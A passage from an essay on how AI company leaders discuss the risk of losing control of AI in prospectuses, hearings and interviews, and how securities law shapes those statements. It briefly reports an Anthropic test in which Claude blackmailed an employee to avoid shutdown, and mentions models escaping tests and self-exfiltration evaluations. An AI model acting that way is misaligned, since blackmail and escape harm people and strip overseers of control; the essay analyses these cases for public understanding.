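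Lawyers write so much because of Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*). The registration statement is the whole filing, including the prospectus. Buyers can sue if it contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or if it omits one that the rules require or that readers need in order not to be misled. They can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the statement, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). The individuals and banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the document, but the company has no such defence.

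Suppose an AI company sells shares at $100 and its prospectus doesn't mention the risk of losing control of its AI. A year later, one of its models escapes from a test and does expensive damage, and the shares fall to $60. A buyer who still holds the shares can claim $40 each. If the company proves that $15 of the fall came from a slump in technology stocks, the claim drops to $25. Now suppose instead that the prospectus exaggerated the danger, nothing happened, and the shares rose to $130. The buyer has no loss to claim, even if the prospectus was untrue.

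Section 11 therefore encourages companies to warn broadly, because listing a doubtful risk creates almost no liability, while omitting a real one may lead to large damages. This makes an explicit warning in a prospectus weak evidence that the chief executive worries about the risk. The incentive applies only to failures that leave shareholders alive to sue, such as a break-in or a forced shutdown, and not to human extinction.

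The same liability can also encourage companies to be carefully vague. A company that writes that its models "could" gain unauthorised access to other people's systems may mislead readers if the models have already done so. In *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks*, the law firm Gibson Dunn advises companies to introduce their risk factors as management's opinions about the future, and to state that they make no factual claims about past events. A chief executive who follows that advice will discuss possible failures more readily than past ones.

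Some commentators expected the fear of lawsuits to soften Anthropic's warnings in its IPO filing. The State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that describing the danger plainly there would give plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators an admission to use against the company. Understating it would also be awkward, because that week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 per cent. The article predicted that the company would describe the danger as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and legal liability. The filing did mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

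There is some statistical evidence that legal rules change how much companies warn. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) compares the risk factors in annual reports from 1996 to 2010 for companies with a high and a low risk of shareholder lawsuits. Until 2005, most companies could choose whether to list risks in these reports. Companies at higher risk of lawsuits wrote more, changed the text more from year to year and made it easier to read. After the SEC made the lists compulsory, the lower-risk companies largely caught up, although the higher-risk ones still wrote more.

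The change after 2005 is the more persuasive finding, because hundreds of managers are unlikely to have discovered new dangers in their businesses just as the SEC changed its rule. The link with lawsuits is weaker evidence. Companies that attract lawsuits may be riskier, and the study could control for that only imperfectly. The study examined annual reports, not prospectuses, and did not concern AI, but the same mechanism should apply.

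### Talking while the shares are on offer

The law firm Ropes & Gray explains in its guide to share offerings that a company may not offer shares to anyone, orally or in writing, before it files its registration statement. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping" and generally count the restricted period from the day the company decides to go ahead with the offering. *Quiet Period*, a page on the SEC's website for investors, explains that regulators and courts read "offer" broadly enough to include remarks that might stir public interest in the company or its shares. Companies may still release factual information about their business.

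This can make a company very terse. When Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, its notice was two short paragraphs long, with no price, number of shares or mention of AI.

These limits discourage executives from talking about the shares, but their effect on warnings about AI is less obvious. A lawyer who thinks frightening talk makes a company look powerful might regard a warning as promotion and tell the chief executive to postpone it. Whatever their lawyers advised, the quiet period didn't stop Amodei or Altman from talking publicly about AI. Amodei's essay urging a slower pace and both men's speeches to the Security Council came months after both companies had announced preliminary applications.

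Once the registration statement is public, executives can go on a roadshow. Section 12 of the Securities Act makes sellers liable for misleading "oral communication" as well as for a misleading prospectus, unless they can show they took reasonable care. Leaving something out of a talk creates liability only if the omission makes the speaker's other words misleading. An executive who talks about revenue and never mentions loss of control therefore runs less legal risk than one who assures fund managers that his models are under control.

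The rules may soon loosen. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies continue more of their ordinary communications around an offering, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). Atkins has also floated protecting companies that leave out publicised events likely to affect most businesses, although no formal rulemaking had begun, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). That protection would help a supermarket drop its paragraph about AI, but it would do little for an AI laboratory, because the risk of losing control of its own models is highly specific to its business.

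### Forecasts that need a warning attached

Executives of listed companies have another reason to put warnings in writing. If a chief executive forecasts that revenue will double and it doesn't, shareholders may sue. In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbor" for such forecasts, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. It protects a speaker who labels the forecast as forward-looking and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. Even without those statements, the speaker is protected unless the shareholders prove that he knew the forecast was false.

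Nelson and Pritchard describe cases in which judges refused protection to companies whose warnings were cursory or were not updated as the risks changed. After July 2026, a company that sells AI agents would be unwise to reuse its warnings from 2024.

For spoken forecasts, though, the safe harbor Congress created lets the speaker state that results may differ and name a written document that contains the warnings. This takes a few seconds at the start of an earnings call. The company gets its legal protection from the document, so it has a reason to put warnings in writing, but its chief executive can spend the next hour on sales without mentioning loss of control.

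Congress excluded forecasts made "in connection with an initial public offering" from this protection and limited it to companies that already report to the SEC. In a letter to the commission, the law professor Amanda Rose argued that the exclusion prevents nearly all public forecasts by management in these offerings. This applies to projections of growth, but warnings still help because courts apply an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", under which enough cautionary language can protect a forecast. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that both public and private companies can use the doctrine. A laboratory going public therefore has good legal reasons to publish many warnings and few forecasts, which could make its prospectus sound gloomier than its chief executive.

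### What a witness risks in Congress

The rules give congressional witnesses much more freedom to leave things out. The main criminal provision, *Statements or entries generally* in the U.S. Code, covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement or conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. In congressional matters, the provision applies mainly to a committee's "investigation or review", and the text doesn't make clear whether a general hearing on AI policy counts as one.

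Obstructing a congressional inquiry is a separate offence. It requires a corrupt purpose, which *Public Law 104-292* (1996) defines to include making misleading statements and withholding documents. The offence could cover a company that hides an incident report from investigators, but it is much harder to apply to a witness who uses his opening statement to talk about electricity prices.

Neither provision requires a witness to volunteer a danger that nobody has asked about. A witness risks prosecution for knowingly making a specific false statement of fact, such as "our models have never left a test environment". An honest guess about the future is safe, however alarming it is, because prosecutors would have to show that the witness didn't believe it. A cautious lawyer would still prefer a vague phrase, such as Altman's "new risk areas" from 2025, to any sentence about a particular test.

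### Who chooses the subject

Questions matter most where the law does not penalize omissions. A committee's chair picks the title of a hearing and shapes the witness list, and the members then have a few minutes each. Ted Cruz called his 2025 hearing *Winning the AI Race*, so even if Altman's fears had not changed, he might have left them out of his testimony because they were off topic.

Analysts on an earnings call have the narrower job of forecasting a company's profits, usually over the next few quarters, so they ask about revenue, margins and spending. Even an analyst who privately puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 5 per cent can't do much with that estimate in a profit forecast for next spring. Analysts also get only one or two questions each, with rivals and clients listening. If an analyst doesn't ask about loss of control, that is poor evidence that he thinks it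 impossible, and if the executive doesn't discuss it, that may just reflect the questions asked.

A podcast host has hours to fill and can keep asking about a vague answer until it becomes clear. Hosts also choose their guests and topics, often out of personal interest. Asking doesn't always work, since Amodei gave one host his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent and later refused to give another a number. But the first host's question produced a number that critics and admirers quoted for the next three years.

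### The executives' own account

The executives prefer an explanation in which they are sincere. In November 2025 *60 Minutes* asked Amodei about the charge that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater", which exaggerated the risks and so helped its reputation and business. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quotes him as replying, "Some of the things just can be verified now." He conceded that only time would settle the rest and that Anthropic would sometimes be wrong, "but we're calling it as best we can."

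Part of this is fair. In a test set up by Anthropic, Claude controlled a fictional company's email, learned that an employee was about to shut it down, and threatened to reveal his affair. Anthropic reported that most of the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail. Outsiders can try to repeat a test like that, but they can't yet check a forecast about systems nobody has built. A test in a fictional company also can't establish how likely a real loss of control is.

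Amodei was defending his sincerity. A fuller defence would be that an executive always says what he believes and varies only the emphasis. The remarks CBS quotes don't go that far, but other parts of the broadcast could be used to support the argument. Amodei mentioned economic effects, misuse and "losing control of the model" one after another. He also predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and CBS reported his hopes that it might help to cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. On that view, a labour committee could ask him about jobs and a medical conference could ask about cancer, and neither would hear anything he didn't believe.

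This defence applies only to changes of emphasis, where an executive spends less time on a subject with some audiences. If an executive tells a podcast host that loss of control is a serious danger and then tells an investor who asks about it that it isn't, the claim itself has changed, and different questions can't explain that.

### What this view predicts

| Setting | Who mostly picks the subject | Legal price of omitting the danger | Prediction |
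|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | The SEC's rules and the company's lawyers | High: buyers can sue | Explicit warnings, even from companies whose leaders rarely warn aloud |
| Earnings call | Financial analysts | Low, once the speaker has pointed to the written warnings | Few warnings, most of them in answers |
| Congressional hearing | The chair and members | Close to nothing, short of deliberate concealment | Warnings where the title or a question concerns safety |
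| Long interview | The host | Nothing | Warnings with hosts who care about the subject, and few with the rest |

Several of these predictions don't distinguish between the explanations. The downplaying account also predicts that executives will say little about losing control on earnings calls, since talk of danger might alarm shareholders. A better test is how an executive responds when an analyst does ask about it. If executives are usually silent because analysts don't ask, he should answer about as fully as he would on a podcast of the same length, but if he is protecting the share price, he should dodge the question. Hearings offer a similar test when two committees with different themes call the same executive within a short time.

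The prediction about prospectuses better distinguishes this view from the view that leaders warn only because warnings sell. If the law produces the warnings, companies whose leaders play down the danger in public should still list it in their filings. Under the other view, those filings should contain little about it.

### Nothing stops a leader from raising it

No rule prevents an executive from bringing up loss of control without being asked, which weakens this view. An earnings call opens with prepared remarks and a hearing with a prepared statement, and the speaker decides what goes into both. Altman's testimony had room for a ten-second sentence on the subject, whatever Cruz called the hearing, and Andy Jassy was not answering questions when he wrote to Amazon's shareholders about generative AI in 2024. If an executive thinks his industry might end civilisation, being off topic is not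 a good enough reason to leave that out when he addresses the Senate or his own shareholders.

Leaders also have some choice over who questions them. A chief executive can accept an invitation from a friendly host and decline one from a host who would spend two hours on extinction. If he does, the questions he gets partly reflect his own preferences, so the setting is not an independent cause of what he says.

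The legal half of the view has a further weakness, because a penalty for omission changes behaviour only if people would otherwise prefer to omit. Nelson and Pritchard cite research showing that managers delay bad news, and the less exposed companies in their own study gave little meaningful warning until the SEC required it. So when a company's prospectus is frank and its earnings call is bland, the law may have forced it to disclose something it would rather have withheld. That would be a version of the downplaying account with legal liability added. The two-audience model has no penalty for lying, and Section 11 adds one in a single setting without changing what the speaker wants in the others.

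This objection is weaker against the view that questions make the difference, because an executive who answers fully whenever someone asks is not hiding his opinion, though he may be choosing not to volunteer it. To tell whether he is reluctant to speak or just lacks the opportunity, one has to look at what he says when he chooses the topic, and whether he gives the same answer when a podcast host, a senator and a fund manager ask him the same question.

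## Do long interviews draw out more?

Some of the fullest statements about losing control of AI come from long podcast interviews, where guests have hours to talk, hosts can ask again, and guests face almost no legal risk. But even there, guests often spend only a minute or two on the subject, and a few of the plainest remarks come from short television interviews. The host's questions and the guest's own views seem to matter more than the interview's length.

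### Lex Fridman's guests

Lex Fridman, a computer scientist with a popular podcast, has asked Altman (twice) and Pichai whether AI might escape control or destroy humanity. He used much the same format each time, so the format can't explain why the answers differed.

Lex Fridman first interviewed Altman in March 2023, six days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. He asked Altman to make the strongest case for the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone. "I think that there's some chance of that," Altman replied, adding that people won't put enough effort into the problem unless they treat it as potentially real. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman recommends one of Yudkowsky's blog posts rather than making the case himself, and says he disagrees with a lot of the post.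 He comes closest to describing a mechanism later, when he says he is "very afraid" of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time.

A year later Fridman asked Altman directly whether he was afraid of losing control of the AI itself. "That is not my top worry as I currently see things," Altman said. He called an AI escaping onto the internet a "theatrical risk", meaning one that would make a good film climax and so gets more attention than slower harms. He was glad that safety researchers were working on it, but thought they had become "super-hung up on this one problem" and that their focus had crowded out other serious risks.

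This exchange took 87 seconds of an almost two-hour interview, according to the timestamps in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Fridman then asked why Altman doesn't use capital letters in his tweets, and they discussed that for more than three and a half minutes.

Altman's two answers are compatible, though they sound very different. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent and the chance of a severe economic shock at 40 per cent could truthfully give both. Fridman also asked different questions, first about an argument for extinction and later about Altman's own fears. But the questions don't fully explain the difference, because Altman said in 2024 that he had at times been more worried about loss of control. In January 2023, when asked for his worst case, he answered "Lights out for all of us," according to Obsolete.

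Altman's 2024 answer doesn't seem to have been tailored to Fridman's listeners either. In Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), an interviewer on stage at Stanford asked him whether the biggest danger from artificial general intelligence would be a cataclysm or something subtler. Altman chose the subtle dangers because people are more likely to overlook them, and gave the example of society failing to adapt quickly enough. He gave both audiences the same message, so the change since 2023 was in Altman (or in what he wanted to say) and had little to do with the setting. The downplaying account can explain that change as the caution of a man with a growing business. But Altman also told Fridman that loss of control might become his top worry again, which is at least consistent with his warning to the UN in 2026.

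In an interview released in June 2025, Fridman put his own "p(doom)" at about 10 per cent and asked Pichai for his. Pichai gave no number. He said that if the danger were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to reduce it, so the risk partly corrects itself. He added, "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high," but said he had "a lot of faith in humanity" to meet the moment.

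That argument works best for dangers that build up slowly and visibly. It is weaker for loss of control, because people may not agree that they have a problem until they can no longer reverse it. Fridman could have raised this, or asked how high "pretty high" was. Instead, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman praised the answer and suggested that AI might save civilisation from other threats, and Pichai agreed.

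In a two-hour interview on Lex Fridman's podcast in December 2023, Jeff Bezos said AI tools were much more likely to help and even save us than to destroy us. Long interviews evidently don't make every executive sound pessimistic about AI.

### Amodei with a specialist and a columnist

In February 2026 Amodei gave long interviews to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who specialises in AI, and to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who writes mostly about politics and religion. If interviewers who know more about AI get executives to say more about losing control of it, Patel should have got the fuller account.

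About an hour and a half into the conversation, Patel asked how the world could stay stable once many people could build "huge populations of misaligned AIs". Amodei said he doubted rival AI systems would keep one another in check, because a single person or model might be able to do damage that nobody else could prevent. In the short run, he wanted developers to do "the right alignment work" and install filters against biological weapons. He also wanted some new form of governance in the long run, with AI systems monitoring for threats without destroying civil liberties. The threats he named were bioterrorism and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), so within a few sentences his answer had shifted from misaligned AI mostly to misuse.

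Patel didn't bring Amodei back to it. He moved on to a Tennessee bill against emotionally supportive chatbots and worried that state laws would deprive people of AI's benefits, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a detailed review on the forum LessWrong, the interview had "essentially no talk about alignment at all" and Patel seemed unworried about catastrophic risks.

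Douthat asked "how fixed is that alignment?" if a company trains AI agents to have human values and then releases millions of them to interact with one another. Amodei explained that present agents don't learn after release. A company deploys copies of one fixed model, so a million agents can meet different situations without their alignment changing. Agents that kept learning at work would bring "all these new alignment problems", he said in the exchange reproduced in *From Dario's February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat*. He suggested that developers might keep AI safe by not building such agents.

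This is a real mechanism, and Amodei described it to Douthat, the generalist. The same technology, which researchers call continual learning, also came up repeatedly with Patel. Patel thinks AI systems can't replace office workers without it and wanted to know when it would arrive. Amodei said that he had some ideas and that it might not be necessary. He also told Douthat that it might not be necessary, so his opinion was the same in both interviews. But Patel asked about continual learning as a missing feature, while Douthat asked whether it was dangerous. This supports the view that the hosts' questions account for the difference in what Amodei said.

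The chapter list for The New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* also has a section on the subject, "What if it goes rogue?", which lasts under six minutes of a 62-minute programme. That is only about 9 per cent of the interview, but much more than Fridman gave Altman in 2024.

Patel's first interview with Amodei, three years earlier, suggests that his format is not the cause. That interview's chapters, as listed by Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, include alignment, whether alignment research needs large models, and "Misuse vs misalignment", which together run for almost 22 minutes. The host, guest and format were the same in 2026, but by then Patel was more interested in the economics of AI.

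Amodei could have raised alignment himself. The LessWrong review suggests that he may avoid explaining how the world might govern powerful AI because any workable plan would involve trade-offs that make "very nasty pull quotes". If so, a podcast's huge audience can make a guest more guarded, however much time he has. But Amodei had recently published a very long essay on the dangers and mentioned it several times, so he was hardly hiding the subject and may have thought he had already covered it.

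### What Amodei's percentages cover

Amodei's estimates of the probability of disaster are the best known of any current AI chief executive's, and people often read them as the probability of losing control of AI. His October 2023 estimate of 10 to 25 per cent was for a civilisation-scale catastrophe from any cause, including misuse and conflict. He introduced the figure on the podcast with the words "I think I've often said", so the host hadn't drawn out something he was keeping private.

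When Amodei balked at giving a number in November 2024, the interviewer said, "You've learned your lesson on this one." Amodei then said that developers should measure risks as they appear, in ways that barely disturb economic progress, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". He gave a number again in September 2025, on stage at a Washington summit held by the news site Axios, so a long podcast evidently wasn't needed to get one from him. He put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent and the chance that they go very well at 75 per cent.

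Amodei's later figure of 25 per cent is the top of his earlier range, but it doesn't necessarily show that he had become more worried, because the two figures may describe different events. According to Mint, "really, really badly" covered outcomes that could destabilise society, threaten human existence or involve severe misuse. A society can be badly destabilised without a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, so the later figure may cover a wider range of outcomes, which would make it higher even if Amodei hadn't changed his mind.

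Totals like these can also hide large changes in the estimate for loss of control. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent, catastrophic misuse at 12 per cent and social breakdown at 9 per cent, counting each possible future only once. His total is 25 per cent. A year later he has raised loss of control to 8 per cent, but better safeguards have persuaded him to cut misuse to 8 per cent. His total is still 25 per cent, and nobody who hears only that figure can tell that his estimate for loss of control has doubled.

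Amodei gave no deadline for either figure, and a 25 per cent chance by 2030 is much more alarming than the same chance by 2100. His 2025 figures also add up to exactly 100 per cent, which leaves no probability for a merely disappointing future. He seems to be using them more to tell an audience that disaster is a serious possibility, though not the most likely outcome, than to report the result of a calculation.

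### Plain questions on television

In February 2023 an interviewer on *CBS Mornings* told Nadella that some very smart people feared AI could mean "lights out for humanity", and asked whether that was a real concern. She said she felt a little silly asking. Nadella granted that runaway AI would be a real problem, but his solution, "to make sure it never runs away", restates the goal. He then made a more practical suggestion, to use powerful models first where "humans unambiguously, unquestionably are in charge".

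Four months later *WIRED* asked Nadella whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence would arrive. He said he was more focused on the benefits, and recalled that the industrial revolution had reached the places where he grew up only much later. In the same interview he said he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. This is less inconsistent with his CBS remark than it looks, because CBS had asked about the end of humanity, while *WIRED* had asked whether a technology would arrive. He could answer the second question without mentioning danger.

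Pichai spoke more directly about losing control of AI on television than in a long podcast interview. His clearest sentence on the subject came on *60 Minutes* in 2023, in reply to a question about AI's downsides that mentioned neither control nor extinction. Two years later, Fridman asked him specifically about the destruction of civilisation, and he talked mostly about how people unite in a crisis.

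Zuckerberg was sceptical in two interviews eight years apart. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical", explaining that machines would go on serving people "unless we really mess something up". He compared those who feared it to people in the 1800s who worried about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane, and argued that a fixation on safety would have prevented flight. The comparison assumes that people can learn from early crashes, but the two sides disagree about whether people could learn from an early loss of control.

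By April 2024 he had become more precise. He said he didn't think anything that Meta or others would be working on "in the next year" was in the ballpark of existential risk. This reassurance was explicit, set a time limit and covered his own company's models. It applied only until April 2025, so the July 2026 break-ins don't refute it, and they were far from existential anyway.

The table applies the five questions from earlier to eight of these interviews.

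| Interview | Mechanism? | How bad? | Probability or date? | Own models? | Who raised the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2016 | No | No | No | No | Interviewer |
| Nadella, CBS, February 2023 | No | "A real problem" | No | No | Interviewer |
| Altman, Fridman, March 2023 | Partly: a fast takeoff | Extinction, in the host's words | "Some chance" | No | Host |
| Pichai, *60 Minutes*, April 2023 | No | No | "At some point" | No | Pichai, in reply to a general question |
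| Altman, Fridman, March 2024 | No | No | No | No | Host |
| Pichai, Fridman, June 2025 | No | End of civilisation, in the host's words | "Pretty high", no figure | No | Host |
| Amodei, Patel, February 2026 | Partly: one model does damage nobody can prevent | Damage to everyone | No | Only among other companies' | Host |
| Amodei, Douthat, February 2026 | Yes: agents that keep learning lose their alignment | No | No | Yes | Host |

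The longest interviews don't draw out noticeably more than the short ones on most of these questions, although Amodei says more about mechanisms in his two. When an answer conveys how bad things could get, the guest has often accepted the host's description. Altman's "some chance of that" sounds dramatic because Fridman had just mentioned the death of all humans. It is weaker evidence of Altman's thinking than a description in his own words would be.

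Something similar happened when Altman spent an hour and a half with the comedian Theo Von in July 2025. Von raised a general listener's worries about work, human purpose and children's well-being. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman agreed with almost all of them and also offered a hopeful vision. A critic would say Altman was tailoring his answers to his host, but he may equally have shared Von's fears, and the transcript would look the same in either case.

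### Choosing hosts and choosing quotations

The hosts in these interviews were not a random sample of people who might question an AI executive. Von recorded his conversation with Altman at OpenAI's headquarters. Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Amodei at Anthropic's headquarters for the *Big Technology Podcast* in July 2025, and his introduction, as transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), promised that Amodei would "fire back at those who call him a doomer". That billing gives a guest a good reason to sound less gloomy. Other long interviews are partly personal profiles. Emily Chang's 70-minute Bloomberg interview with Amodei in June 2026 covered his San Francisco roots and his reasons for leaving OpenAI, according to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

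But Altman went back to Fridman after 2023, and Amodei went back to Patel after more than 20 minutes on alignment, which suggests that leaders don't choose hosts mainly to avoid awkward questions about extinction. Perhaps they value those audiences enough to put up with the questions, or don't mind them. The hosts may also have asked gentler questions the second time because they wanted a third interview, but Patel more likely changed the subject because he had written an essay on continual learning in the meantime. He told Amodei that he kept hearing other podcasters ask Amodei about that essay. Hosts copy one another, so ten interviews with the same leader may contain far fewer than ten independent choices of topic.

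The selection of passages after the interview may distort the comparison more. Few people read a two-hour transcript, and the passages that spread are those that work as headlines. Pichai's exchange with Fridman about doom took about three minutes. Within three days of the interview's release, the trade site PPC Land had made the exchange a separate story, *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025).

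Shortening an answer can also change its subject. In the 2023 interview, after Fridman had brought up the control problem and asked about superintelligence, Altman said his current worries were disinformation, economic shocks or something else nobody was prepared for. He said that these didn't require superintelligence or "the machine waking up and trying to deceive us". Fortune (2023) included this in a list of his quotations, under the claim that AI could destroy the economy, but left out the part about the machine waking up. Readers couldn't see that Altman had been ranking loss of control below other dangers.

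People who fear loss of control shorten quotations too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for halting the race to superintelligence, mainly because of misalignment. They write that experts broadly agree about the threat from misaligned AI and that company leaders share this understanding. Their first example is Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, but they leave out the rest of his sentence, in which he included misuse and conflict. They also write that Altman "has called" superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, without mentioning that he wrote this in 2015. They don't cite his remark to Fridman nine years later that losing control wasn't his top worry, which would not have supported their argument.

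Selecting passages by topic can distort comparisons between interviews and other settings. Suppose a leader gives 20 interviews and discusses loss of control in four. A collection of his statements on the subject will contain only those four, and a reader who compares them with complete transcripts of 20 earnings calls will conclude that he is far more alarmed in interviews. Some of the difference may be real, but much of it comes from comparing selected passages with whole documents. The table above has the same bias, because a search for remarks about danger mostly finds interviews in which somebody asked about it.

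### Interviews against prepared texts

Prepared texts vary at least as much as interviews do. In late January 2026, a few weeks before he spoke to Patel and Douthat, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a warning about AI's imminent risks that ran to about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Read aloud at 150 words a minute, it would last over two hours. Amodei told Patel that he wrote it so that policymakers, economists and national security professionals might act faster. His answer to Patel about governing misaligned AI largely condensed what he had already written.

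Altman's record is similar. His 2015 blog post and his UN speech were prepared texts about the danger from AI itself, while his August 2026 podcast warning, a month after the break-ins, was about control by a handful of companies. His September 2024 essay didn't mention extinction. A prepared text can be frank, since an executive can give loss of control as much space as he likes, but no one presses him if he leaves it out.

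Interviews draw out some things that executives seldom say in speeches. Fridman got Altman to say where loss of control ranked among his worries, which is more informative than repeating that it matters. Asking for a number can also show that a leader would rather not give one, as it did with Amodei in 2024. Long conversations sometimes produce admissions that don't help the speaker. Amodei had denied on *60 Minutes* that Anthropic was engaged in "safety theater", but a few months later he told Patel that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder, as Fortune reported. He praised that safety work in the same sentence, which softened the admission, but he made it while his company was trying to convince investors of its prospects.

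## Do hearings and oaths draw out more?

Hearings and trials mostly haven't produced fuller statements about losing control of AI than interviews have, even though a sworn witness can less easily choose who questions him or avoid a question than a podcast guest can. Altman was vaguer under oath in 2023 than he had been in interviews earlier that year, and what he did say depended heavily on how the senators worded their questions.

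### Altman's worst fear

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified about rules for AI before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, swore in all three, as is the committee's custom. In his opening statement Altman said AI "creates serious risks" and suggested licences for models above a certain level of capability, but he didn't say what the worst risks were. Montgomery was more reassuring, saying "These systems are within our control today," according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

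Blumenthal then read Altman a sentence Altman had written in 2015 about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence. It came from a blog post about extinction, in which Altman described a machine that doesn't care about people and wipes them out while pursuing some other goal. Blumenthal offered a milder reading. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," he said, adding that this was his own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's was, and whether Altman shared his concern.

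Altman answered the easier of the two questions this raised. He expected AI to have a significant effect on employment but was optimistic about the jobs of the future. He said that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that its users have a great deal of control over it. He did not tell Blumenthal that the sentence had nothing to do with jobs.

After giving his own views on employment, Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen "a lot of different ways". If the technology went wrong, he said, "it can go quite wrong".

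News reports have often quoted Altman's remark about "significant harm" as a stark warning, but it is unclear what harm he meant. He gave no mechanism or probability, and the phrase could cover anything from a financial crash to extinction. He had been more explicit about extinction in two interviews that January and March, when he was not under oath.

Altman may have been brief for innocent reasons. Blumenthal had seven minutes to question three witnesses. He may also have already heard a fuller answer, since he later said he had talked to Altman privately and agreed that Altman cared "deeply and intensely". Marcus, who sat next to Altman, said Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" in a way that television didn't convey. Such first-hand evidence about candour is rare, and Marcus was no ally of Altman's. His remark supports the view that Altman was frightened of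 something but doesn't show what.

### Better questions at the same hearing

Senator John Kennedy got a more specific answer by posing a more unusual hypothetical. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could, on purpose or by accident, use AI "to kill all of us", and then demanded two or three reforms in plain English. When Montgomery spoke of governance and rules, Kennedy interrupted with "Governance by whom?" and "Which rules?"

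Altman answered last, after watching this. He proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of its developer's computers. Kennedy had asked about people misusing AI to kill, but Altman's example was a way that developers could lose control of a model.

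Altman's written testimony for the same hearing describes what looks like the same kind of test in much duller language. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) covers privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity before outside testing. It then reports that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, had made a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4's "ability to carry out certain autonomous actions". That phrase would have given a senator little reason to picture an AI escaping. Earlier in the document, Altman describes current systems as "still human-directed". His prepared text was more guarded on this point than his spoken answer, although he could write as much as he wanted and had only a minute or so with Kennedy.

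Altman's list changed again when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under a licensing law. Altman wanted to send a considered reply later, but Ossoff pressed him to "opine". Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents, then added, "Things like that." He left out self-replication, which he had brought up with Kennedy earlier that morning. He was improvising both times, so the omission probably means only that Ossoff's question made him think of other examples. But quoting just one of these answers would misrepresent what worried him.

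Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether developers should pause for six months. Altman said OpenAI had seen nothing to make it hold off training its next model for fear that "we'd create something dangerous even in that process", then added, "But that may happen." This is one of his more informative remarks because it concerns OpenAI's own models and accepts that one could be dangerous before release. The model behind the Hugging Face breach three years later was also unreleased, though already in testing.

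These exchanges took up a small part of a hearing that lasted almost three hours. Thirteen senators asked questions, and only Blumenthal and Kennedy brought up the end of humanity. The others asked mostly about elections, privacy, lawsuits, songwriters' royalties, local newspapers and children. Hawley listed the harms he had noted: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulated behaviour, manipulated opinions and damaged elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" but went on to the proposed pause without waiting for a reply.

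Towards the end, Altman indirectly raised the missing subject himself. He said the hearing had spent most of its time on current risks, which he thought appropriate, but that senators should also discuss how to confront the challenges of more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. He deserves some credit for bringing this up unprompted, but he didn't say what the challenges were, and no senator asked.

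### Amodei before the same subcommittee

Ten weeks later, on 25 July 2023, Amodei testified to the same subcommittee, again chaired by Blumenthal. In his written testimony, he sorted the dangers by how soon they might arrive, starting with short-term ones such as bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. In the medium term, which he put at two to three years, he feared that AI would help people misuse biology on a large scale. He placed loss of control among the long-term risks. He wrote that AI systems might become harder to control as they gained autonomy and the ability to act on the outside world, and that at the extreme a powerful system could threaten all of humanity.

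Amodei gave most of his attention to biological weapons because he considered them both severe and near. A reader could take his testimony as a warning about misuse with a paragraph on loss of control added. But he explained in his prepared text how control could be lost and how serious that would be, before any senator asked. Altman had not done that in his opening statement.

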